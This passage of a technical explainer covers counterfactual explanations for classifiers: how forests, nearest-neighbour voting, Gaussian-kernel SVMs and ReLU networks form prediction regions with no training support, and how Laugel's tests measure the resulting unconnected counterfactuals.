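ACE compares each candidate with the same set of points that it uses to fit its statistical model. In the benchmarks, this set starts with 15 or 30 points, which the user can take from the training data or draw at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The set then grows with every query. A candidate may therefore look typical partly because of points that ACE generated earlier, in which case a good score does not even establish data proximity.

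Guerrero and Rojas also use the factor to compare methods. They convert it into an affinity score, which is 1 for typical points and falls towards 0 for outliers. On a dataset of German credit applicants, ACE averaged 0.94 and a competing method, BayCon, averaged 0.23. They infer that ACE's counterfactuals are more feasible and actionable. The scores are some evidence that ACE stays closer to the points it compares with, but Guerrero and Rojas did not check for paths. The classifiers in these benchmarks were random forests, which also produced the isolated square in the iris data, and a counterfactual inside such a square could have an affinity of 1.

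Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, use the factor as an incentive instead of a filter. They train a neural network to build counterfactuals by changing one feature at a time, and to produce each possible result with a probability proportional to a reward. The reward multiplies four parts, for reversing the decision, staying close to *x*, changing few features, and plausibility. With the sign written the usual way, the plausibility part is

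*R*ₚ(*e*) = exp(min{0, 1 − LOF(*e*)}).

The plausibility reward equals 1 for any point whose factor is at most 1, about 0.61 for a factor of 1.5 and 0.37 for a factor of 2. A user can raise it to a power between 0 and 1 to set how much it counts. Furman and colleagues set the power to 0 in their tests on fully discretised data, which switches the reward off. They set it to 0.4 in tests that included continuous features.

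They describe this reward as keeping counterfactuals on the data manifold of the target class, the part of the feature space where real cases of that class lie. But the formula doesn't include the class, and the accompanying text describes comparing a counterfactual with its neighbours in the whole training set. Even a version restricted to the target class would have the same weakness as *P*. With *k* = 1, the unconnected counterfactual at 1.1 would get the full plausibility reward of 1, while the connected one at −10 would get exp(−33), which is almost zero.

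Furman and colleagues also use the factor in their evaluation, reporting the median of its logarithm. On the five datasets with continuous features, CounterFlowNet's medians range from 0.20 to 0.34, or factors of about 1.2 to 1.4 if the logarithm is natural. At least half of its counterfactuals are therefore not strong outliers. As with ACE, the evaluation does not test whether they are connected.

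CounterFlowNet produces a sequence of points from the original case *x* to *e*, but this sequence is not an epsilon-chain that justifies *e*. Unlike such a chain, it has to cross the decision boundary, and it need not pass near a training point.

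## How classifiers form prediction regions that contain no training data

A counterfactual can fail the connectedness test only if it lies in an unsupported region of the classifier. These regions have two origins. The first is extrapolation. Where a classifier has seen no examples, its prediction depends on how its formula extends beyond the data. This may be how the support vector machine came to predict an iris species in a far corner of the measurement space. The second origin occurs within the area the data occupy, when a classifier combines several partial patterns that add up to a class at a spot where no example of that class lies, as in the random forest's isolated square. Laugel and colleagues name both origins, but the mechanism differs between families of classifiers, and some families do not form unsupported regions.

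### Three classifiers without unsupported regions

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. With two classes, it predicts one where *w*·*x* + *b* > 0 and the other where *w*·*x* + *b* < 0. Each prediction region is one side of a flat boundary, so it is convex. If the classifier correctly predicts at least one training point of a class, that point justifies every counterfactual of that class.

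The condition can fail when refusals are rare. The fitted model may then grant a loan to every applicant in the data, so its "refuse" region lies beyond them and contains no training data. The argument also holds only if the boundary is flat, and including squared features or products of features would make it curved.

Each test in a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the points that reach the same leaf (an end point of the tree) fill a box. If every leaf contains training points and predicts their majority label, each box contains at least one training point that the tree classifies correctly. A straight line inside the box connects that point to any counterfactual in the same box. The tree may have many separate "grant" boxes, but each contains a successful applicant from the training data.

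A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the class of the closest training point. Let *a* be the training point closest to *e*, *p* any point on the straight line between them, and *b* any other training point. Then:

*d*(*p*, *a*) = *d*(*e*, *a*) − *d*(*e*, *p*) ≤ *d*(*e*, *b*) − *d*(*e*, *p*) ≤ *d*(*p*, *b*).

The equality holds because *p* is on the line, the first inequality because *a* is the training point closest to *e*, and the second because going from *e* to *b* through *p* cannot be shorter than going directly. So *a* remains the closest training point along the whole line, and the prediction does not change. (With Euclidean distance, a tie can occur only at *e* itself.) The classifier labels *a* correctly because *a* is its own nearest neighbour, unless a training point with another label has exactly the same features.

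This last classifier memorises every label in the training data, including the wrong ones, so overfitting does not by itself create unsupported regions. If the records wrongly list a refused applicant as successful, the classifier forms a small "grant" area around her, which counts as supported under the definition.

### Votes that succeed only between the data

The proof for one neighbour does not hold when several neighbours vote. For example, a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier on a single feature might have training points of class A at 0 and 2 and of class B at −0.6, −0.5, 2.5 and 2.6. It predicts A only where both A points are among the three nearest.

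At 0, the three nearest points are 0 itself, −0.5 and −0.6, so B wins by two votes to one. At 2, B wins in the same way. As we move right from 0, the point at 2 gets closer and the point at −0.6 gets farther away, until at 0.7 both are 1.3 away. Just past 0.7, the three nearest points are 0, −0.5 and 2, so A wins. By symmetry, A keeps winning up to 1.3. The classifier therefore predicts A on the interval (0.7, 1.3), which contains no training points, and misclassifies both A points.

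The example still holds if the classifier predicts some class A points correctly. With three more A points at 10, 10.1 and 10.2, it predicts A for everything above 6.3, which is correct around 10. It still predicts B from 1.3 to 6.3, so the interval around 1 remains unsupported. The nearest counterfactual for an original case at 1.4 would lie in that interval.

Trees can produce the same effect when they vote. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the data and lets it consider only some of the features at each split, so its trees disagree. Suppose there are two features, *u* and *v*, with blue training points at (0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.7), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), and red ones at (0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.5). Three trees vote:

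- The first sees the blue points and the red point at (0.5, 0.9), and splits only on *u*. It predicts red on the vertical strip 0.4 < *u* < 0.6.
- The second sees the blue points and the red point at (0.9, 0.5), and splits only on *v*. It predicts red on the horizontal strip 0.4 < *v* < 0.6.
- The third sees only blue points and never predicts red.

The forest predicts red only where two trees vote red, which happens where the strips cross, in a small square around (0.5, 0.5). This square contains no training point, although every prediction region of each individual tree contains at least one. The forest misclassifies both red points because each lies in only one strip.

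If several red points at (5, 5) are added to the training data of all three trees, each tree separates them from the blue points by splitting at the midpoint, 2.85. The third tree splits on *u*. The forest now predicts red wherever *u* exceeds 2.85, which is correct for the new points. The square remains, and a second unsupported region appears above it, where *u* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *v* exceeds 2.85. This region is far from any training point, but the first tree votes red there because of its strip, and the second because of its new split. The same voting rule can therefore produce both a pocket within the data and an unsupported region beyond them.

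Such pockets also occur in trained forests with high accuracy. Laugel and colleagues trained a three-tree forest on 70% of the half-moons dataset, an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents. The forest classified 98% of the remaining points correctly, but the region it assigned to one class contained a square pocket assigned to the other, with no training points of the pocket's class inside it.

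Adding trees creates more places for strips to cross. Together, the trees divide the feature space into cells, and the points in a cell reach the same leaf in every tree. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) tracks how the number of cells grows with the number and depth of trees, capping the count at five million, and separately counts the "live" cells, which contain data. In one of its examples, a counterfactual outside the live cells is closer to the original case, so a search that minimises distance can select a point outside them.

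An empty cell can still be part of a supported region. Before the extra red points are added, the six-point example has nine cells, three of which are empty. Two of the empty cells are blue and border cells that contain correctly classified blue points, so any counterfactual in them is connected. The third, the red square, is not connected. Restricting a search to live cells, which contain training points, would exclude the red square but also the two connected blue cells.

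### Gaussian kernels and the space around the data

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel also adds up contributions from training points, but each contribution fades with distance. Label the classes *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. The classifier predicts the sign of

*g*(*x*) = Σ *α*ᵢ *y*ᵢ exp(−*γ* ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²) + *b*.

Here *x*ᵢ is a training point, *α*ᵢ ≥ 0 is its fitted weight, and *b* is a constant called the bias. A larger *γ* makes the kernel narrower. Each training point raises or lowers *g* around itself in a bell shape.

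If *x* is at least a distance *r* from every training point, the absolute value of the sum is at most (Σ *α*ᵢ) exp(−*γr*²). As *r* grows, this bound falls to zero and *g* takes the sign of *b*. The classifier therefore assigns all points far enough from the training data to one default class, regardless of which training points are nearest.

Which class becomes the default depends partly on how many examples each one has. Suppose the kernel is so narrow that the bells barely overlap, and regularisation is weak enough for the machine to fit every training point at *g*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ. At a training point, only its own bell matters, so *α*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ, and hence *α*ᵢ = 1 − *b**y*ᵢ. Training also forces the weights of the two classes to balance, so that Σ *α*ᵢ*y*ᵢ = 0. Combining the two conditions gives

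*b* = (*n*₊ − *n*₋) / (*n*₊ + *n*₋),

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of training points in each class. The larger class gets the empty space.

In one example, class B (*y* = −1) has points at −1, 0 and 1, and class A (*y* = +1) has points at −2 and 2. With *γ* = 10, the bells barely overlap, *b* = −1/5, and the weights are 1.2 for the A points and 0.8 for the B points. The machine predicts A from about −2.4 to −1.6 and from about 1.6 to 2.4, and B everywhere else. The B regions below −2.4 and above 2.4 extend without limit. They are unsupported because they contain no B points and every path from them to the B points crosses an A interval. For an original case at 2.2, the nearest counterfactual is at about 2.4, in one of these unsupported regions.

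With *γ* = 0.1, the kernel is ten times as wide. If regularisation still allows an exact fit to the same five points, the A points at ±2 and the B points at ±1 each get a weight of about 8.0, the B point at 0 gets a weight of zero, and *b* is about +1.9. The machine then predicts B between roughly −1.5 and 1.5, and A everywhere else. The far regions now contain the A points at −2 and 2, so every region contains training data.

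A narrow kernel thus breaks up the prediction regions, but separate regions can still have support. In the first version, both A intervals contain an A point that the machine classifies correctly, but the B region outside them contains no correctly classified B point. In two or more dimensions, the outer region normally stays in one piece, and it is unsupported only if the other class encloses all the default class's correctly classified points. The limits of the feature space can cut the outer region into separate corners, and each corner then needs its own training point for support.

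### What width and depth allow in neural networks

A layer of a neural network can fold the feature space. The common ReLU unit returns max(0, *t*) for an input *t*. Two such units can compute max(0, *u*) and max(0, −*u*), which add up to |*u*|. If later layers predict class A whenever |*u*| is between 2 and 3, the network predicts A for *u* between 2 and 3 and also between −3 and −2. If all the training data have a positive *u*, they may fully support the prediction in the first interval, but the second contains no data. Training may leave the prediction there unchanged because no example in that interval produces an error to correct.

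The fold needs two units for a single input. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that certain narrower networks cannot have separate pieces at all. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first hidden layer has no more units than the input has features, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
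- The weight matrices have full rank, so no layer discards more dimensions than its width requires.
- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero, satisfies this.

The prediction region of each class is then in one piece. The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, a class occupies an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex and therefore in one piece. Undoing the activation function keeps it in one piece, because the function is continuous, one-to-one and reaches every value. Undoing the linear step also keeps it in one piece, because the points that map to the same value form a flat set with no gaps. Repeating this for each layer gives a single region in the feature space. If the network also classifies one training point of a class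 correctly, that point justifies every counterfactual of the class.

Small changes to the network can remove the guarantee of connected regions. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on a two-feature problem in which one class occupied separate areas. With two hidden units, the network could learn only a connected region, but with three it learned separate pieces. They also constructed a ReLU network with two features and two units in every layer whose region for one class is in two pieces, so the theorem does not hold for ordinary ReLU even at that width.

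*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves a weaker result for ReLU networks. If no layer has more units than there are features, every piece of a prediction region extends to infinity. This rules out an enclosed pocket like the forest's red square, but not unsupported regions that run outwards. A connected region can also split into separate pieces when the feature space is bounded, as an example in the paper shows. With Alice's four features, neither theorem applies to a network that has a layer of five or more units.

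Depth affects how many separate pieces a class's prediction region can have in a network of a given size. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Ergen and Grillo, 2023) builds networks that fold the feature space repeatedly. Each layer divides the space into small cubes and maps all of them onto one, so a single area of a class in the final layer appears in every cube. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units if the network can also get deeper, but only polynomially if its depth is fixed. Two hidden layers can still produce any number of pieces if they are wide enough. The pieces survive small changes to the weights, but Ergen and Grillo chose the weights by hand, and training may never come near them.

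### Paths between images in trained networks

Experiments on trained image classifiers have found far less separation than the theory allows. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) studied CaffeNet, an early network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The paper's algorithm tries to connect two images of the same predicted class by a path that stays in that class. It starts with the straight line between them. If the line leaves the class, the algorithm moves the midpoint by the smallest change that restores the class, then repeats this on each half until sampled points along the whole path have the right prediction.

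They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings and found a path every time. In the first setting, both ends were validation images. In the other two, one end was a validation image, and the other was either an image of a different class or a random point, altered just enough to get the same prediction as the validation image. An altered image is in effect a counterfactual, so these two settings come close to testing connectedness, although Laugel's test uses a correctly classified training image instead of a validation image. With no failures in 1,000 random trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

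The paths were nearly straight, but the regions were not convex. A random mixture of two images from a region stayed in it about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually did not. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (Gu and Borovykh, 2023) reports a similar result for a more recent network, ResNet50, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Of 25 pairs from the same class, a straight line joined 19 and a curved path joined the other six.

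In the largest and newest of these experiments, reported in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested whether prediction regions have holes. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took four images that a network assigned to the class and joined them in a loop, using Fawzi's path algorithm for the four sides. They then tried to fill the loop with a surface of constant prediction, and succeeded with all 6,000 loops across six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. The loops' 24,000 sides bear more directly on connectedness, since each is a path between two images. Sixty-one loops needed substitute images or a rerun, so the 100% success rate partly reflects second attempts.

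Swaminathan and Akgün could check the prediction only at a finite number of points. In two of the surfaces, they looked more closely at 8,450 points and found six with the wrong class. They also tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. The method detected the hole when its radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, the resolution of the search, but missed it when the radius was half that or less. Like an epsilon-chain, the method can therefore miss a thin strip of another class.

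The narrow-network theorems cannot explain these results. In a smaller test on CIFAR-100, Swaminathan and Akgün used a network whose first layer is wider than its input (65,536 units for 3,072 values), and they filled all 2,000 loops. With untrained networks of the same design, they filled only 877 of 1,520. They first had to adjust the untrained networks' outputs, because the networks otherwise assigned almost every image to one class, so the difference may not be due to training alone.

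Other researchers have found many separate pieces, but only looked at slices of the feature space. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, drew straight lines between random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and counted the stretches of each line where the prediction stayed the same. A trained ResNet18 network averaged about 3.3 stretches per line. Nine in ten random pairs come from different classes, so even a classifier whose prediction changed once between images of different classes and never between images of the same class would average about 1.9. Larger learning rates and smaller batches of training images gave fewer stretches.

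In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues counted the separate pieces of prediction regions on planes through three training images of the same class. As they widened the network, both the count and the test error rose to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit the training data, and then fell. The survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) reports the same pattern for ResNet18. Width therefore makes separate pieces possible, but beyond a certain point, wider trained networks have fewer of them on these planes.

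Neither count measures unsupported regions. As Li and colleagues point out, two areas that look separate in a slice may join outside it. Mouton and colleagues come closer by measuring how much of each plane belongs to pieces that contain none of the plane's three training images, but such a piece may contain another training image or connect to one outside the plane. A nearby boundary doesn't imply a separate region either. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds boundaries close to natural inputs within large subspaces, but each class region could still be in one piece.

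The number of dimensions probably explains much of the contrast between slices and paths. To isolate a pocket, other classes must block every direction out of it, and each ImageNet image these networks receive has 150,528 values that can change. A loan application has a handful of features, and a crossing of two strips is enough to enclose a pocket. All of these experiments used images, so they give little reason to expect connected regions in a neural network trained on loan applications.

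## How often counterfactuals fail the test

Laugel and colleagues designed two procedures to measure how common unconnected counterfactuals are. Local Risk Assessment searches for unsupported regions around an original case before anyone has picked a counterfactual. Vulnerability Evaluation checks the counterfactual that a given method returns. Both need the training data, so an explainer that can only query the classifier cannot run them. They are useful for auditing a classifier or comparing explanation methods.

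### Searching around the original case

Local Risk Assessment starts at the original case *x* and works outwards:

1. Find *a*₀, the training point closest to *x* among those that the classifier correctly assigns to another class. Draw a ball around *x* that just reaches *a*₀. Since *a*₀ is itself a connected counterfactual, the ball always offers at least one good answer.
2. Draw *n* points uniformly from the ball, query the classifier at each, and keep those that get the same class as *a*₀. These are the candidates.
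3. Cluster the candidates together with *a*₀, using DBSCAN as described earlier. Every candidate in the same cluster as *a*₀ is connected.
4. If other clusters remain, find *a*₁, the next closest correctly classified training point of that class. Sample the shell between the distance of *a*₀ and the distance of *a*₁, cluster the new points of the right class together with *a*₁, and join them to any earlier cluster less than *ε* away.
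5. Repeat with *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on. A cluster that joins up with a training point becomes connected. One that gains no new points from a shell is closed off, so it counts as unsupported.

The search ends once it has classified every cluster from the original ball. If it runs out of training points first, any cluster still growing also counts as unsupported. This rule flags regions that extend into empty space, such as the far corner in the iris example.

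Let *n*U be the number of unconnected candidates in the original ball and *n*J the number of connected ones. The procedure gives two scores:

- *S* is 1 if *n*U > 0, and 0 otherwise.
- *R* = *n*U / (*n*U + *n*J).

*S* records whether the ball contains any unsupported region. *R* estimates the fraction of the counterfactual space in the ball that is unsupported, which is also the chance that a randomly picked candidate is unconnected.

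The one-dimensional bank from earlier shows how the scores work. It grants loans between −10 and 1 and between 1.1 and 1.3, and its successful applicants are at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98. The refused applicant at 1.07 is 0.09 from the closest successful one, so the ball runs from 0.98 to 1.16. The classifier grants loans in two stretches of the ball, from 0.98 to 1 and from 1.1 to 1.16. Widening the search to the applicant at 0.8 extends the second stretch to 1.3, and going on to 0.5 adds nothing, so the second stretch is unsupported. It makes up three quarters of the approved length within the ball, so *S* = 1 and *R* = 0.75.

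### Testing what a method returns

Vulnerability Evaluation starts with cases where *R* is at least 0.25, a threshold that Laugel admits is arbitrary. For each case, the method under test produces a counterfactual *e*, and the procedure runs the same kind of search centred on *e*. The first ball reaches the closest training point that the classifier correctly assigns to the class of *e*, and the shells widen from there. The score *J* is 1 if *e* joins a cluster containing such a training point and 0 otherwise.

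A high *R* doesn't mean that a method will fail. In the same example, the ball around a refused applicant at 1.045 runs from 0.98 to 1.11. A third of this applicant's counterfactual space is unsupported, which is enough for the case to enter the evaluation. But the nearest counterfactual, at 1, is connected. A method that minimises distance gets this case right without any information about the training data, because the supported stretch happens to be closer.

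### The first results

Laugel and colleagues ran both procedures on four datasets: the small Iris and half-moons datasets, house prices in Boston, and records of US defendants that the news organisation ProPublica collected to study predictions of reoffending. They trained a random forest of 200 trees on 70% of each dataset and explained its predictions for the rest. On the Boston data they also trained a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, to check that the problem was not specific to random forests.

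The last three columns give the share of returned counterfactuals that were connected, counting only cases with *R* of at least 0.25.

| Data and classifier | Average *S* | Average *R* | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 0.41 | 0.05% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 0.37 | 7.0% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, forest | 0.63 | 16.0% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
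| Boston, support vector machine | 0.29 | 6.1% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 0.81 | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

In the recidivism dataset, four in five defendants had an unsupported region nearby, more than in any other dataset, yet nearly all the counterfactuals that the three methods returned were connected. These results are compatible because *S* measures only whether there is an unsupported region somewhere in the ball, and a single large one could account for every affected defendant. The average *R* of 26.6% includes the defendants with no such region, so among the affected ones roughly a third of the candidates were unconnected. A method that picked its counterfactual at random from the ball would fail at that rate for the affected defendants, but none of the three methods picks at random.

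The location of the unsupported regions within the ball also matters. *R* gives every part of the ball the same weight, and with many features most of a ball's volume is close to its surface. In ten dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 7% of the radius. A large unsupported region near the surface therefore raises *R* but has little effect on Growing Spheres, which stops at the first counterfactuals it finds.

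Conversely, a tiny pocket right beside *x* might give an *R* of only 0.01 even though every search for the nearest counterfactual ends in it. Vulnerability Evaluation leaves such cases out, so its results do not give an overall failure rate. If failures were no more common among the excluded defendants, at most about 6% of all the recidivism counterfactuals would be unconnected, but nobody tested those defendants. Laugel and colleagues found a failure rate of 17.8% across every test case in their small iris experiment, but they used only one classifier, with a setting chosen to produce empty regions.

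The table's lowest share, 63%, is for iris, but something is wrong with that row. An average *R* of 0.05% is hard to reconcile with any flower having an *R* of 25% or more, because the test set held at most 45 flowers and one such flower would raise the average to at least 0.56%. The 0.05 may be a fraction, meaning 5%, but the printed standard deviation of 0.04 would then allow only one flower with an *R* of 0.25, because two would make the spread too large. Either way, the 63% seems to rest on very few flowers or on a misprint. The half-moons result, where Growing Spheres failed in a third of the selected cases, is safer to quote.

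### Differences between classifiers

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, concluded that the choice of learning algorithm strongly affects the risk. Laugel later gave figures for five classifiers on six datasets, dropping iris and adding data on wines, German credit applicants and the popularity of online news articles. The two new classifiers are XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another within each class. The table shows the average *S*.

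| Dataset | Random forest | XGBoost | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes | *k* nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Wine | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Boston | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| News | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Recidivism | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
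| Average | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The forest's scores on half-moons, Boston and recidivism and the support vector machine's score on Boston exactly match the earlier ones, even though the stated share of data used for training rose from 70% to 90%. Laugel probably reused the earlier scores, in which case they are not a replication.

Forests and XGBoost have the highest averages. Laugel attributes this to both combining many weak classifiers, which fits the crossing strips described earlier. Classifiers with similar values of *S* can still have unsupported regions of different sizes. On the German credit data, almost the same share of applicants had an unsupported region in their ball with the forest as with the nearest-neighbour classifier, but the average *R* was 0.44 for the forest and 0.31 for the nearest neighbours. For the support vector machine it was only 0.10, although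 three quarters of applicants had such a region.

Laugel also suggests that simple classifiers, such as naive Bayes, are less accurate but do better on connectedness. The figures only partly support this. Laugel measured predictive performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. On the German credit data, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours both scored 0.66, but *S* was 0.27 for naive Bayes and 0.92 for nearest neighbours. On recidivism, the support vector machine scored 0.82 and the forest 0.81, but *S* was 0.50 for the support vector machine and 0.81 for the forest. A court that switched from the forest to the support vector machine would therefore have far fewer affected defendants without losing predictive performance. A bank would have to choose between better prediction and a lower *S*, because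 the forest was the best predictor of German credit by some distance (0.75) but also tied for the highest *S*.

Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. The ball extends to the nearest correctly classified training point of another class, so it is larger for cases far from the decision boundary, and a larger ball is more likely to include an unsupported region. A dataset with well-separated classes could therefore get a high *S* partly because its balls are large.

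### Why overfitting does not settle the matter

Overfitting is an obvious possible cause, and Laugel tested it on the Boston data by varying one setting of each classifier. The random forest's maximum tree depth went from three levels to no limit, and the support vector machine's *γ* went from 0.03 to 1, which narrows the kernel. Both changes let a classifier follow its training data more closely, and the average *R* tended to rise in both experiments.

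A forest of three trees trained on the half-moons data shows one way this happens. With no depth limit, the trees grew to 14 levels, and the ball around one case contained a pocket with no training points of its class, which gave the case an *R* of 0.13. When Laugel capped the depth at 10, the pocket merged with a neighbouring region that did contain such points, and *R* fell to 0.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are an exception to this pattern. With *k* = 1, the classifier memorises its training data and has no unsupported regions, for the reason given earlier. Raising *k* is the usual way to reduce overfitting, but it makes unsupported regions possible. A classifier with *k* = 3 had several unsupported regions on a two-measurement version of iris, even though it was 98% accurate. On half-moons, *R* showed no clear downward trend as *k* increased from 1 to 10.

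Limiting depth or widening the kernel also doesn't guarantee that every unsupported region will disappear. If a classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data, that is good evidence against overfitting, but not against unsupported regions.

### Connectedness and distance in the later tests

Laugel also repeated Vulnerability Evaluation with random forests on five datasets, generating three counterfactuals for each selected case. The lowest shares of connected counterfactuals were much lower than before. On the news data, 30% of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were connected, compared with 46% for HCLS and 77% for LORE. On the German credit data, the shares were 59%, 65% and 100%, respectively.

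Averaged over the five datasets, Growing Spheres did worst on connectedness and best on distance. Its counterfactuals were connected in 62% of cases and lay 0.90 from *x*, measured on rescaled features. HCLS reached 74% at a distance of 1.38, and LORE 91% at 1.46. Laugel takes this as a sign of a trade-off between connectedness and closeness. Laugel and colleagues had also reported that methods can reduce the risk of unconnected counterfactuals by giving explanations farther from the original case.

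Distance from *x* cannot fully explain the differences in connectedness. On both the Boston and the German credit data, HCLS's counterfactuals were farther from *x* than LORE's but were connected less often. The three methods also differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would push one method's counterfactuals outwards in stages and check connectedness at each stage.

More than half of HCLS's news counterfactuals were unconnected, even though HCLS searches for counterfactuals with a high predicted probability. This suggests that a classifier can be highly confident in regions that no training data support. If so, requiring a minimum probability would be a poor way to screen counterfactuals.

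On recidivism, the connected share for Growing Spheres dropped from 94% in the first round of testing to 70% in the second, while its results for half-moons and for the Boston forest stayed the same. Laugel does not comment on the drop. It is hard to explain because both rounds used the same method, data and kind of classifier, so neither recidivism figure deserves much confidence.

### Errors from sampling

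Both procedures depend on the number of sampled points, *n*, and on the step length, *ε*. Laugel and colleagues set *ε* to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour in the sample. If 10,000 points fill a two-dimensional ball of radius 1, the typical nearest-neighbour distance is about 0.01, but the largest is around 0.03. A single point far from the rest can therefore make *ε* so large that chains jump across genuine gaps and every candidate appears connected. Laugel and colleagues know of this problem and run the procedure ten times for each case, which reduces the effect of a bad run but does not correct it.

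Laugel later changed the rule to use only *a*₀ and the candidates, leaving out sampled points of the original class. This ensures that *a*₀ always has a neighbour within *ε*, but a pocket that receives exactly one sampled point can never show up as separate. For example, suppose the candidates for the applicant at 1.07 are 0.985, 0.995, 1.12 and 1.14, with *a*₀ at 0.98. The largest distance to a nearest neighbour is 0.02, so the procedure correctly finds two clusters, and *R* is 0.5. Without 1.14, the nearest neighbour of 1.12 is 0.995, so *ε* rises to 0.125, all the points form one cluster, and *R* falls to 0. The larger *ε* may also hide other pockets that received many points.

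Sampling can also err in the other direction. Laugel keeps *n* constant as the shells widen, although their volume grows. In 20 dimensions, extending the radius by a tenth adds a shell with almost six times the volume of the original ball. If a region continues into that shell but no sampled points there are close enough to link up, the procedure classifies the region as closed off and unsupported.

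The number of features is the most serious obstacle. In *d* dimensions, a ball of radius *r* takes up a share *r*ᵈ of a ball of radius 1. With *n* sampled points, a neighbour therefore typically turns up at a distance of about

*r* = *n*^(−1/*d*).

For 10,000 points, this gives a spacing of 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.40 in ten and 0.63 in 20. At a spacing of 0.63, a chain can get from the centre of the ball to its surface in two steps, so it provides almost no information about the region between them. The true spacing in 20 dimensions is even larger, because most points lie near the surface and have neighbours on one side only. A spacing of 0.01 in 20 dimensions would take 10⁴⁰ points.

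Laugel checked that *n* was large enough by raising it until *R* stopped changing. The published check covers four half-moons cases, which have two features. Laugel notes that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The news data had 58 features in the group's 2017 experiment, which would put the spacing at about 0.85. The worst result of all, 30% for Growing Spheres on news, therefore comes from the dataset on which the procedure is least reliable, and it is unclear in which direction the error would go.

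More points also take more time to process. DBSCAN may have to compare every pair, so the work grows with *n*², and 10,000 points make about 50 million pairs. In the worst case the procedure repeats this for each of the *p* correctly classified training points of the other class, so the total work is of order *pn*². In practice most cases needed fewer than ten rounds, even where *p* was several thousand. Laugel and colleagues consider the running time acceptable for a diagnostic run once. It matters more for a method that would have to check thousands of candidates while searching for a counterfactual.

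### What other researchers measure

Rasouli and Yu (2021), in *CARE*, found that most work on counterfactuals had paid little attention to connectedness, and they suspected that this was because of the computation required. They also objected that many methods treat data proximity as a substitute for connectedness. Their method seeks both. To avoid running DBSCAN for every candidate, they fit a related algorithm, HDBSCAN, once to a large sample and then look up each candidate's cluster. HDBSCAN chooses its own distance thresholds, so the user does not have to find a good *ε*. However, "connected" then no longer refers to steps below a stated length, so CARE's results are not directly comparable with those from Laugel's procedures. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) keeps the original yes-or-no score, subject to "an appropriate value" of *ε*.

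Recent benchmarks focus on properties other than connectedness. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets. They measured whether each counterfactual gets the intended prediction, how far it is from *x*, how many features it changes and how plausible it is. They measured plausibility with a statistical model that estimates how densely the data of a class fill each part of the feature space, using the classes that the classifier predicts rather than the recorded ones. A counterfactual among applicants whom the classifier wrongly accepts can therefore score well, even though none of those applicants could support it under Laugel's definition. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) lists seven widely used measures, including closeness to the training data but not connectedness.

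The experiments on iJUICE come closer to measuring how often counterfactuals fail. They cover 14 datasets and ten competing methods, and score each counterfactual by how many of the ten closest training examples of its class it is connected to. But they mainly report the methods' rankings, which don't show how many counterfactuals had no connection. The check also divides each continuous feature into only ten steps, so it can easily miss a thin strip of the other class. Almost all the published failure rates still seem to come from Laugel's group.

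Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, distinguish "supported" from "unsupported" changes of prediction, but they use the words in a different sense. For each of the neural networks they studied, they trained a linear classifier on its embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces from images or texts. They then tested whether moving an embedding a limited distance changed the prediction. Two classifiers for handwritten digits differed by about one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the prediction changed. This adds to the evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to how counterfactuals behave.

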